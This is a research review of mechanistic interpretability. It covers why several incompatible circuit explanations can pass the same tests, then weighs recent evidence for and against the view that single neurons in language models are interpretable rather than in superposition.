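These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Their circuit test is also easy to pass, because XOR has only four combinations of inputs. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though adding gates beyond the fourth made no significant difference. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In the small networks, choosing the simplest explanation still left more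 than one candidate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names underspecification as one of two causes of non-identifiability. Underspecification means the researcher has tested the network too narrowly, as when every doctor in the test sentences is male. The paper recommends restricting the explanations allowed, for example to simple probes.

The other cause is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, as can happen with backup heads. If two proposed circuits each contain a different one of these pathways, testing them on more sentences won't show which is right, because each describes a real pathway but omits another. The paper's remedy is more targeted interventions.

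### When the translation does the work

The swapping test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. According to this theory, a network implements an algorithm if we can translate its activations into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. The translation is called an alignment map. The theory allows any reversible function as an alignment map, but distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed directions in GPT-2 small, uses only linear maps that rotate the activation space.

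Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom the test cannot rule out any algorithm that solves the task. For any such algorithm and any network that solves the task, some map gives a perfect match. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer gives different inputs different activations. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

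To see how a map can do this, take the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. A powerful enough map can pass the test as follows:

1. No two sentences have the same activation, so the map can identify the sentence from the activation.
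2. The map works out which name is repeated and puts the answer in a slot reserved for the variable.
3. The experimenter replaces the contents of the slot with those from a sentence in which the first name is repeated.
4. The map, run in reverse, has to turn this mixture back into an activation. No real sentence produces the mixture, so the map can assign it any unused activation, including one that makes the later layers output "Kristi".

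The swap has the predicted effect even if the network never kept track of which name was repeated.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. They trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and reached 100% accuracy on this task even when the models had random weights. The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they can't do the task. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model matched the algorithm well only once it had learned the task.

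More powerful maps can also undo a finding about where variables are located. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, linear maps matched two algorithms well in the first layers but poorly in the third, suggesting that the relevant variables were in the early layers. Non-linear maps matched both algorithms almost perfectly in all three layers. The match for a third algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still not powerful enough. Training may not find a perfect map even though the theorem proves that one exists.

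The obvious reply is to restrict the maps, and linear maps are a natural choice because a network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can use a direction straight away. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and suggest using them where there is reason to think a feature is linear. But networks seem to encode some features non-linearly, and linear maps would miss those. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be, just as nobody found one for probes. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

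A researcher should test a map on names, as well as sentences, that it wasn't trained on. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments, the maps worked on new sentences, but when the researchers used one set of names for training and another for testing, accuracy was low. A map that works only for the names it was trained on has probably memorised them.

### Three explanations of one kind of network

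Researchers have twice revised an explanation of how small networks combine permutations. A permutation rearranges a set of objects, and doing one permutation after another gives a third. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S5. The networks receive two members of this group, x and y, and have to output xy, the result of doing y and then x.

The mathematics is easier to see in S3, which has only six members. We can picture them as the ways of picking up an equilateral triangle and putting it back on its own outline. We can leave it as it was, turn it by 120 or 240 degrees, or flip it over one of its three lines of symmetry.

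Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Each move of the triangle corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined move. Mathematicians call such a translation of a group into matrices a representation, written ρ. On this account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and gives every candidate answer z the score

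score(z) = trace of ρ(xy) × ρ(z⁻¹)

where z⁻¹ is the move that undoes z, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If z is the right answer, undoing it cancels xy and leaves the identity matrix, which has a trace of 2. If z is wrong, a turn or a flip is left over. A turn has a trace of 2 × cos 120° = −1, and a flip has a trace of 0. The right answer therefore always scores highest.

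The evidence looked strong. In a network trained on S5, the scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the matrices for xy almost exactly from the hidden neurons. Removing the main matrices from the activations raised the network's loss, a measure of its errors, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that the explanation treated as noise did not raise the loss.

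Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, and proposed that each neuron helps to determine a simple fact about the answer, such as whether xy moves corner 1 to position 3. The permutations that make this move form a coset, a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the full one.

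Suppose y moves corner 1 to position p, and x moves whatever is in position q to position 3. Corner 1 ends up in position 3 exactly when p = q. If the three positions have the values −2, 0 and 2, one neuron computes value(q) − value(p) and another computes value(p) − value(q). These networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, so one of the two neurons fires whenever p and q differ, and neither fires when corner 1 ends up in position 3. When either fires, it counts against every candidate that moves corner 1 to position 3. With enough such checks, only one candidate is left.

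Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation on 128 networks trained on S5. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not follow a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of only the signal from x reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signals left it at 100%, as expected if only the difference between them matters. A less obvious prediction was that the network should do at least as well with the absolute value in place of ReLU, because one neuron could then compute what had taken two. When they made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell.

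They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a representation whose matrices are single numbers. But they could explain why the logits had matched the traces. In S3, we can compare each candidate's trace with the number of corners that it puts in the same position as the right answer does:

| Candidate | Trace | Corners in the right position |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 3 |
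| Off by a flip (three candidates) | 0 | 1 |
| Off by a turn (two candidates) | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always the number of correct corners minus one. A network that only checks corners would produce logits that match the traces perfectly, so we can't use the match to choose between the two explanations.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both explanations were incomplete. (Wilson Wu, the lead author, had no part in the reply to Makelov and colleagues.) The matrix explanation left out how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices, and the coset explanation left out which values the neurons use. Any three different numbers would make the difference zero in the right cases, but with values of −2, −1.99 and 2, the neurons would hardly react to some wrong cases.

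In their explanation, each corner's value is where it falls along a line through the triangle's centre. A complete circuit for S3 has nine neurons, one for each pair of a corner and a position, and all nine use the same line. The neurons' effects on the logits also come from the triangle. For each unit of activation, a neuron lowers the logits of candidates that make its move by 1 and raises all others by ½. No neuron fires for a move that the right answer makes, so the right answer's logit only goes up. Every wrong answer's logit is lowered by at least one neuron. In S5, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, which need 25 neurons.

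This explains what both earlier teams saw. The matrices move the corners around, so the neurons' values follow the representation. The values depend only on where a corner goes, so they are also constant on cosets. This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another of the same size, because a complete circuit for the rarer one needs at least 100 neurons.

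### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues had an explanation that fitted the earlier evidence, but so had Stander and colleagues. To test both more severely, they used a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is to use an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number, with less computation than it would take to run the network on every input. For the group networks, the proof works like this:

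1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than that difference.

If the margin is 10 and the difference can be at most 4, the real network must give the right answer. If the difference could be 12, the proof guarantees nothing for that input, even if the network is right. The geometry makes the proof short because the idealised network has the same margin for every pair of inputs. One run is enough to find that margin.

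A proof is stricter than an ordinary ablation. Mean ablation replaces the parts an explanation leaves out with typical values, which may happen to be harmless. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that uses the most damaging values possible. A proof also covers every input, and a false explanation cannot produce a bound above the true accuracy.

The length of the proof matters because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input showed an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that used part of their explanation guaranteed 95.3% with about four million times less computation. An even shorter proof that relied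 on more of the explanation guaranteed only 70%, because the explanation didn't match the networks exactly.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and tried to prove a bound for each. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% every time. Their own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but for roughly half it gave 0% or close to it. Many of the networks where it failed did not fit the explanation. In some, the neurons did not all use the same line, and in others, necessary neurons were missing. Excluding these networks raises the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%. But Wu and colleagues looked for the faults after seeing which proofs had failed, so 50.4% is the fairer summary of how widely their explanation applies.

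All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so neither could have revealed the difference. Interventions might not have revealed it either. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, the results still supported that explanation.

A bound of 0% does not refute an explanation, however. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for the coset explanation themselves, and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The method is also hard to extend to larger models. Each component has small errors that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, so the bound can quickly fall to zero. Even when the bound is high, another explanation might support an equally good proof.

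### Different circuits, same mechanism

The three explanations of the group networks made different claims about how the networks work, but two circuits can look just as different without being competing explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their sequence-copying task, in which a Pythia model sees a series of words, then the start of the same series again, and has to supply the next word. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data. For each of five models, they ran the ACDC algorithm three times on each band and three times on a mixture of bands, which gave 75 circuits.

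The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare words were larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare words in a special way, because the connections that ACDC had found for only one band also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The models' internal activations were also interchangeable between bands.

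Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. If two connections do the same job, ACDC can remove either but not both, and a slight difference in the input words can determine which one stays.

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying a word after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of them used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference in those six. In the Pythia models, the method could have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points. It also could not detect differences between token positions or between features within a single component.

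Many of the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR may differ only in which redundant components they keep. Even so, a researcher who runs ACDC once and calls the result "the circuit" might get a different circuit from another run.

### One true mechanism, or a useful model

When several explanations pass every test, what a researcher should do depends partly on what she thinks an explanation is. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the realist view that a trained network contains its own explanation, in the form of the computations it has learned, and that researchers are trying to extract it. On this view, a good explanation must match the network's activations step by step, not just its outputs, and two incompatible explanations cannot both be right.

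*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model built to answer certain questions about the network. The researcher should say in advance which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how she will measure its errors. Two explanations that answer the questions equally well are then equally good for that purpose. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

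The experiments show a weakness in each view. The realist needs a translation between the explanation's steps and the network's activations, and Sutter and colleagues showed that an unrestricted translation can make almost anything match. The pragmatist can make the task too easy by listing too few questions. All three explanations are adequate if the only question is what the group networks output, but the matrix explanation does not explain what happens when the absolute value replaces ReLU.

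Writing down the questions is useful on either view, because the researcher then has to say what would count as a mistake. The realist's stricter standard matters most for questions nobody thought to list, such as how a model will respond to a new kind of jailbreak.

### Looking for disagreement

A researcher can choose between two explanations only where they predict different results, as with the "doctor" and "male" readings. For example, the neuron in the XOR network could be either an OR gate or an AND gate. Its activation is 2 when both inputs are 1, and 1 when only one input is 1. To test the two explanations, a researcher can set both inputs to 1 and replace the neuron's activation of 2 with 1. If the neuron is an OR gate, it is still on, so the network's output should stay at 0. If it is an AND gate, it is now off, and the network, which computes "A or B, but not both", should output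 1. Replacing the activation with 0 would be less informative, since either gate would then be off.

She can search automatically for sentences on which two circuits in a language model disagree. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the circuits agree on 9,800 of 10,000 new sentences. On each of the other 200, exactly one circuit matches the model. If the first matches on 150 and the second on 50, their overall agreement with the model differs by only one percentage point, but the first matches three times as often when the two disagree. She can pick out the 200 sentences without looking at the model's answers, so the selection doesn't favour either circuit.

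When explanations name different components, a researcher should compare them using interventions. If one circuit includes a head that the other leaves out, she can ablate that head, both alone and together with any likely backups. Anyone defending the circuit without the head should then have to explain the result. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend requiring researchers to justify what their explanations exclude.

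When a thorough search finds no disagreement between the two explanations, the researcher can report both, or claim only what they have in common. For circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the discovery algorithm several times and keeping the connections that most of the runs select.

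## A worked case: can single neurons be read?

Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and researchers also have to choose between explanations of this broader observation. If superposition is the cause, a "date neuron" will usually hold parts of several features, which researchers first have to separate with an SAE or a similar tool. If most neurons instead have a single function, researchers can study them directly. Much of the field had come to accept superposition, but in October 2026 one of the people whose work had helped to persuade it wrote that the standard example had been a mistake.

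### A car among the dogs

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detected cars. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover.

Storing a feature across neurons that already detect other things could save a neuron. Suppose four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, with an activation of 1, and a car makes all four fire at 0.5. A later neuron could detect the car by adding the four activations and subtracting 1.5. A single dog gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is below zero, so the later neuron does not fire. A car gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it fires. The four neurons now represent five features. Two of the breeds in one picture would also add up to 2 and be mistaken for a car,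 but this causes few errors if such pictures are rare.

The scheme needs a later neuron that reads the combination, but Cammarata writes in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that "nothing reads that combination". In the terms used for the date neuron, the 2020 study made the strongest kind of claim, about a whole mechanism, with evidence for only half of it. The circuit was also the only one of its kind that Cammarata and Olah showed. Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other in print.

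He now attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation and composition. An Anthropic note on distributed representations treats composition and superposition as separate dimensions. In a compositional code, one neuron might respond to shiny surfaces and another to round shapes, and both would fire for a wheel. The representation of the wheel is spread over two neurons, but neither responds to an arbitrary mixture of features.

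Cammarata also has a new explanation for the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks it detects a V shape that both share. People easily find themes like this after the fact, but this one can be tested. If he is right, the neuron should fire on a bare V, and fire much less on a cat or car once the V is edited out.

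His claim about the car circuit could also fail. Someone would have to find a later neuron that fires on cars, takes input from those dog neurons, and stops firing when the experimenter removes only the car-related part of their activity. If nobody ever finds one, superposition loses only one piece of evidence. Other networks, or other parts of this one, might still use it.

Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 bears more directly on superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer made sense to the early researchers. Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a network packs unrelated features together when it runs out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most mixed neurons.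 Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. The two explanations predict different results here, but the test depends on someone judging that a neuron is "easily interpretable", and in BERT, annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about nine in ten neuron "poles" have one main function, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand about 2–4%.

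A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. GPT-2's neurons are nearly silent below zero, but many newer models use neurons with two lists of input weights:

n = SiLU(x · w_gate) × (x · w_up)

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves most negative ones close to zero. If the gate's sum is 4 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the other sum is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts its output weights from the residual stream instead of adding them.

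Counting poles makes the neurons look cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron that fires positively on dates and negatively on football scores has two poles with one job each. Most earlier researchers counted whole neurons and would have called it polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Counting poles is still reasonable, because the two signs have opposite effects on the residual stream.

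Cammarata acknowledges in a note that the share also depends on how far down the range of activations one looks, on the layer, and on what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its firings seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool had missed because it checked only the preceding text. In samples he has examined more closely, he puts the share of "non-arbitrary mixtures" nearer 97% for strong activations, but the samples are small and the standard is looser than responding to one thing. He says he gives an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

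In 2023, by contrast, the automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. This matches a count in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, where GPT-4's explanations captured more than half the variance for 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress, because the older figure counts neurons whose activations a description could predict numerically, while the newer one, from a different model, counts jobs that an audit has judged to be related.

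Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalisation": during training, a neuron also starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Chains like this are easy to invent, such as one that runs from dates to anniversaries, weddings, rings and then boxing. Before accepting that a neuron's responses are related, researchers should check how often people see a link between two responses taken from different neurons. The order in which a neuron learns its responses offers a stricter test. If Cammarata is right, each new response should begin close to an existing one. Researchers could save copies of a model throughout training and see whether the real histories fit this rule better than histories pieced together from several neurons. Cammarata has watched neurons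 develop and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. In the original InceptionV1, he chose to follow the least readable neurons he could find, which is better evidence than following the clearest ones.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Some of the evidence for reading neurons came before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested the belief that a circuit made of neurons has to be much larger than one made of SAE features.

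In their main task, Llama 3.1 8B had to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", it should give "does" a higher logit than "do", and after "The athletes that the managers like", "do" should have the higher logit. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this choice, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates. The estimate multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the effect of each unit of activation on the difference between the two verbs' logits. If the activation is 3 for one sentence and 1 for the other, and each unit adds 0.2 to the logit difference, the neuron scores 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

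They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the others with their average activations and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs per template. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those 200 also did almost as much damage as ablating all the neurons.

Earlier work had reached a different conclusion because it compared SAEs with the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the neurons' contributions have been added together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, and their circuits were about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAE features. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

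This shows that the model uses these neurons to choose the verb. But a circuit can be small even if every neuron in it is polysemantic. The same 200 neurons might do something unrelated when the model reads a recipe, and testing on sentences about athletes and managers wouldn't reveal it.

A second experiment comes closer to showing what the neurons do. The model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it had to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues' method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the top answer in the way the label suggested. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another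 state. Changing the "state" group's activations didn't change the top answer.

They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions, and in a majority they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the neuron does the specified job on this kind of question. The evidence for the circuit as a whole is weaker, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions and could pick a different multiplier for each group. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. One could test whether the labels matter by giving random groups from the other 234 neurons the same choice of multipliers and counting how often they produce a change that fits equally well.

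### One model examined closely

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues published a technical companion to his essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

All five work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a financial stake in the claim that its approach works. This makes replication by outsiders more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

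The companion paper lists three outcomes that would have counted against its view. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or nobody might be able to describe them precisely enough to predict when they fire. Naming these outcomes makes the claim easier to test, though a test would still need a numerical threshold for "rarely".

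Tigges and colleagues first ablated the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on strong activations, which matters because these are also the easiest to describe. The result doesn't mean that 92.2% of neurons are useless, because the ablated neurons change from token to token.

Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on how much of the loss a model could avoid. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this point about SAEs, whose apparently small effects on loss could be equivalent to removing most of a model's training compute. Suppose the loss is 2.0, and 1.7 of it comes from text that no model could predict. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to the avoidable 0.3, an increase of 19%. If each doubling of training compute cuts avoidable loss by a tenth, the ablated model performs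 like one trained with about a third of the compute. Apart from the 2.9%, these numbers are invented, but they show how a small percentage could hide a considerable drop in performance. Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on capabilities as modest.

Some of the weak activations may also have a specific function. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) studied a group of neurons with especially tangled responses and found that the model uses some of their weak outputs for syntax. These outputs are small but nonzero, and occur when the sum going into the neuron is below zero. Ablating the weakest activations would tend to remove these outputs.

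The second test concerns what counts as one job for a neuron. Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's firings into "modes" by which components drove the neuron and which later components used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers also compared the neurons with random directions, the kind of control that had badly damaged claims about BERT's neurons.

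This definition is more useful than having a single topic because it takes account of what the model does with the neuron. But a neuron that fires on two unrelated topics could still have one mode, if the same components drive it and use it in both cases. Finding that most neurons have one mode therefore doesn't establish that most neurons respond to one topic. Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts as a secondary question, and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

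Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, because almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate a passage about Denver from a cake recipe, but not necessarily from a passage about Utah. If a neuron rarely fires, most of the passages flagged in ordinary text could also be false alarms, even at 95% accuracy.

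The 73% figure comes from a harder test. They ablated a neuron, put simulated activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

share recovered = damage repaired by the simulation ÷ damage that could be repaired at best

If ablation raises the loss by 0.10, and at most 0.08 of that increase can be repaired, a simulation that repairs 0.058 recovers 73% of the repairable loss and 58% of the total increase. The test covers only strong activations, but it rewards a description for capturing the part of the neuron's behaviour that affects the model. The result would be easier to interpret if it were reported with the share recovered by a constant activation, which requires no knowledge of what the neuron detects.

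The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This requires a description that is at least partly right, but one that is too narrow would still pass this test.

### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than what makes it fire. Both authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, so this evidence comes from outside Goodfire.

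One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of John's Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the word "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an earlier automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is relevant to superposition because a neuron always adds the same list of output weights, multiplied by its activation. If those weights contained both "March" and "goalkeeper", the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the one that didn't fit.

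The figure depends on the tool used to translate a neuron's output into concepts, since a second concept that the tool can't express would go uncounted. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) looked for directions within a neuron's weights that strongly favour a few words and barely affect the rest of the vocabulary. In the same Llama model and a small Gemma model, they split single neurons into several "vocabulary channels" and ablated the channels separately. The two findings can both be true if a neuron's channels are usually related, or if one usually dominates. They would conflict if unrelated channels in one neuron often affected the same prediction.

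Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to studying neurons. The first is that representations change from layer to layer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The second, which they partly accept, is that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A person could therefore read each neuron correctly and still need to understand the whole group to know how the model recalls the fact.

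### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. On 28 November, a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) reported results for 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token uses the whole MLP, and six were mixtures of experts. The group allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

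In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

| Dense family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
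| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The 7.8% of neurons kept in Goodfire's test also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With the shared expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

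Neurons in an expert can also look selective because the router sends them only certain tokens. The group tested this in two other mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

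The post's title overstates these results. Needing 286,000 neurons for a prediction doesn't mean any of them is hard to read. But the numbers do matter to anyone who hopes to explain a whole prediction by reading neurons one at a time.

### The case for superposition

The case for superposition can start from geometry rather than the car circuit. In a stream of 768 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1 ÷ √768, or 0.036, so reading one feature picks up about 3.6% of another's strength. With ten other features active, equally strong and with random signs, the errors add up to about √10 × 3.6%, or 11%. With a hundred active, they reach 36%. If only a few features are active at a time, a network can store many more features than it has dimensions with little interference. A commenter on *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in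 superposition* argues that for a well-trained network with sparse features, not using superposition would be inefficient.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed with toy networks that training does find this solution. Reinterpreting InceptionV1 doesn't affect that result. But the toy networks had to pass a known list of independent features through a few dimensions, so they show that superposition can arise but not how common it is among a language model's neurons.

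Defenders can also object to how the new studies treat weak activations. If a neuron holds a small part of many features, most of those parts will appear as weak activations. An audit that concentrates on the strongest activations would miss them, and the neuron would seem to represent only one feature. The best reply is the ablation result, in which removing most of the weak activations raised the loss by 2.9%. The strength of that reply depends largely on whether 2.9% is a small rise.

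Two other findings support the older view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main directions along which activations vary gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. A forum post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, describes most MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B as dense and polysemantic, though its author calls the results highly experimental. Cammarata blames the architecture for the messy neurons in the original InceptionV1 and might say the same of AlexNet, but that wouldn't explain the Gemma result.

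The two sides may partly be talking about different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that using it everywhere would cause too much interference, and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 neurons all write to a stream of 768 numbers, so if every neuron had a distinct job, their output directions would have to overlap, and the stream would have to hold their outputs in superposition.

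Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out. The "John" neuron, for example, fires on unrelated texts because they call for the same word. Finding many neurons like this would provide a rival explanation for their polysemanticity, but wouldn't show that the stream contains no overlapping features.

Other researchers were unimpressed for broader reasons. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that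 how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects to the choice of text. Developers want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. The 2–4% of poles that Cammarata's team doesn't understand would also be a large number, somewhere between 65,000 and 130,000 of the roughly 3.3 million in Qwen3-32B.

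### Which results would settle it

These studies support different kinds of claim, and each could fail in its own way.

| Study | The most it supports | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata, on Qwen3-32B | Most poles fire strongly on related texts | Raters see links just as often between jobs from different neurons |
| Arora and colleagues | The model uses a few hundred neurons for these tasks, and some have the stated job | Random groups of important neurons steer the answers as well |
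| Tigges and colleagues | Descriptions capture much of the strong activity that affects the output | Descriptions fail on similar texts, or in other models |
| Shone and Dunlap | A neuron usually writes one concept at a time | Another tool finds unrelated second concepts that change predictions |
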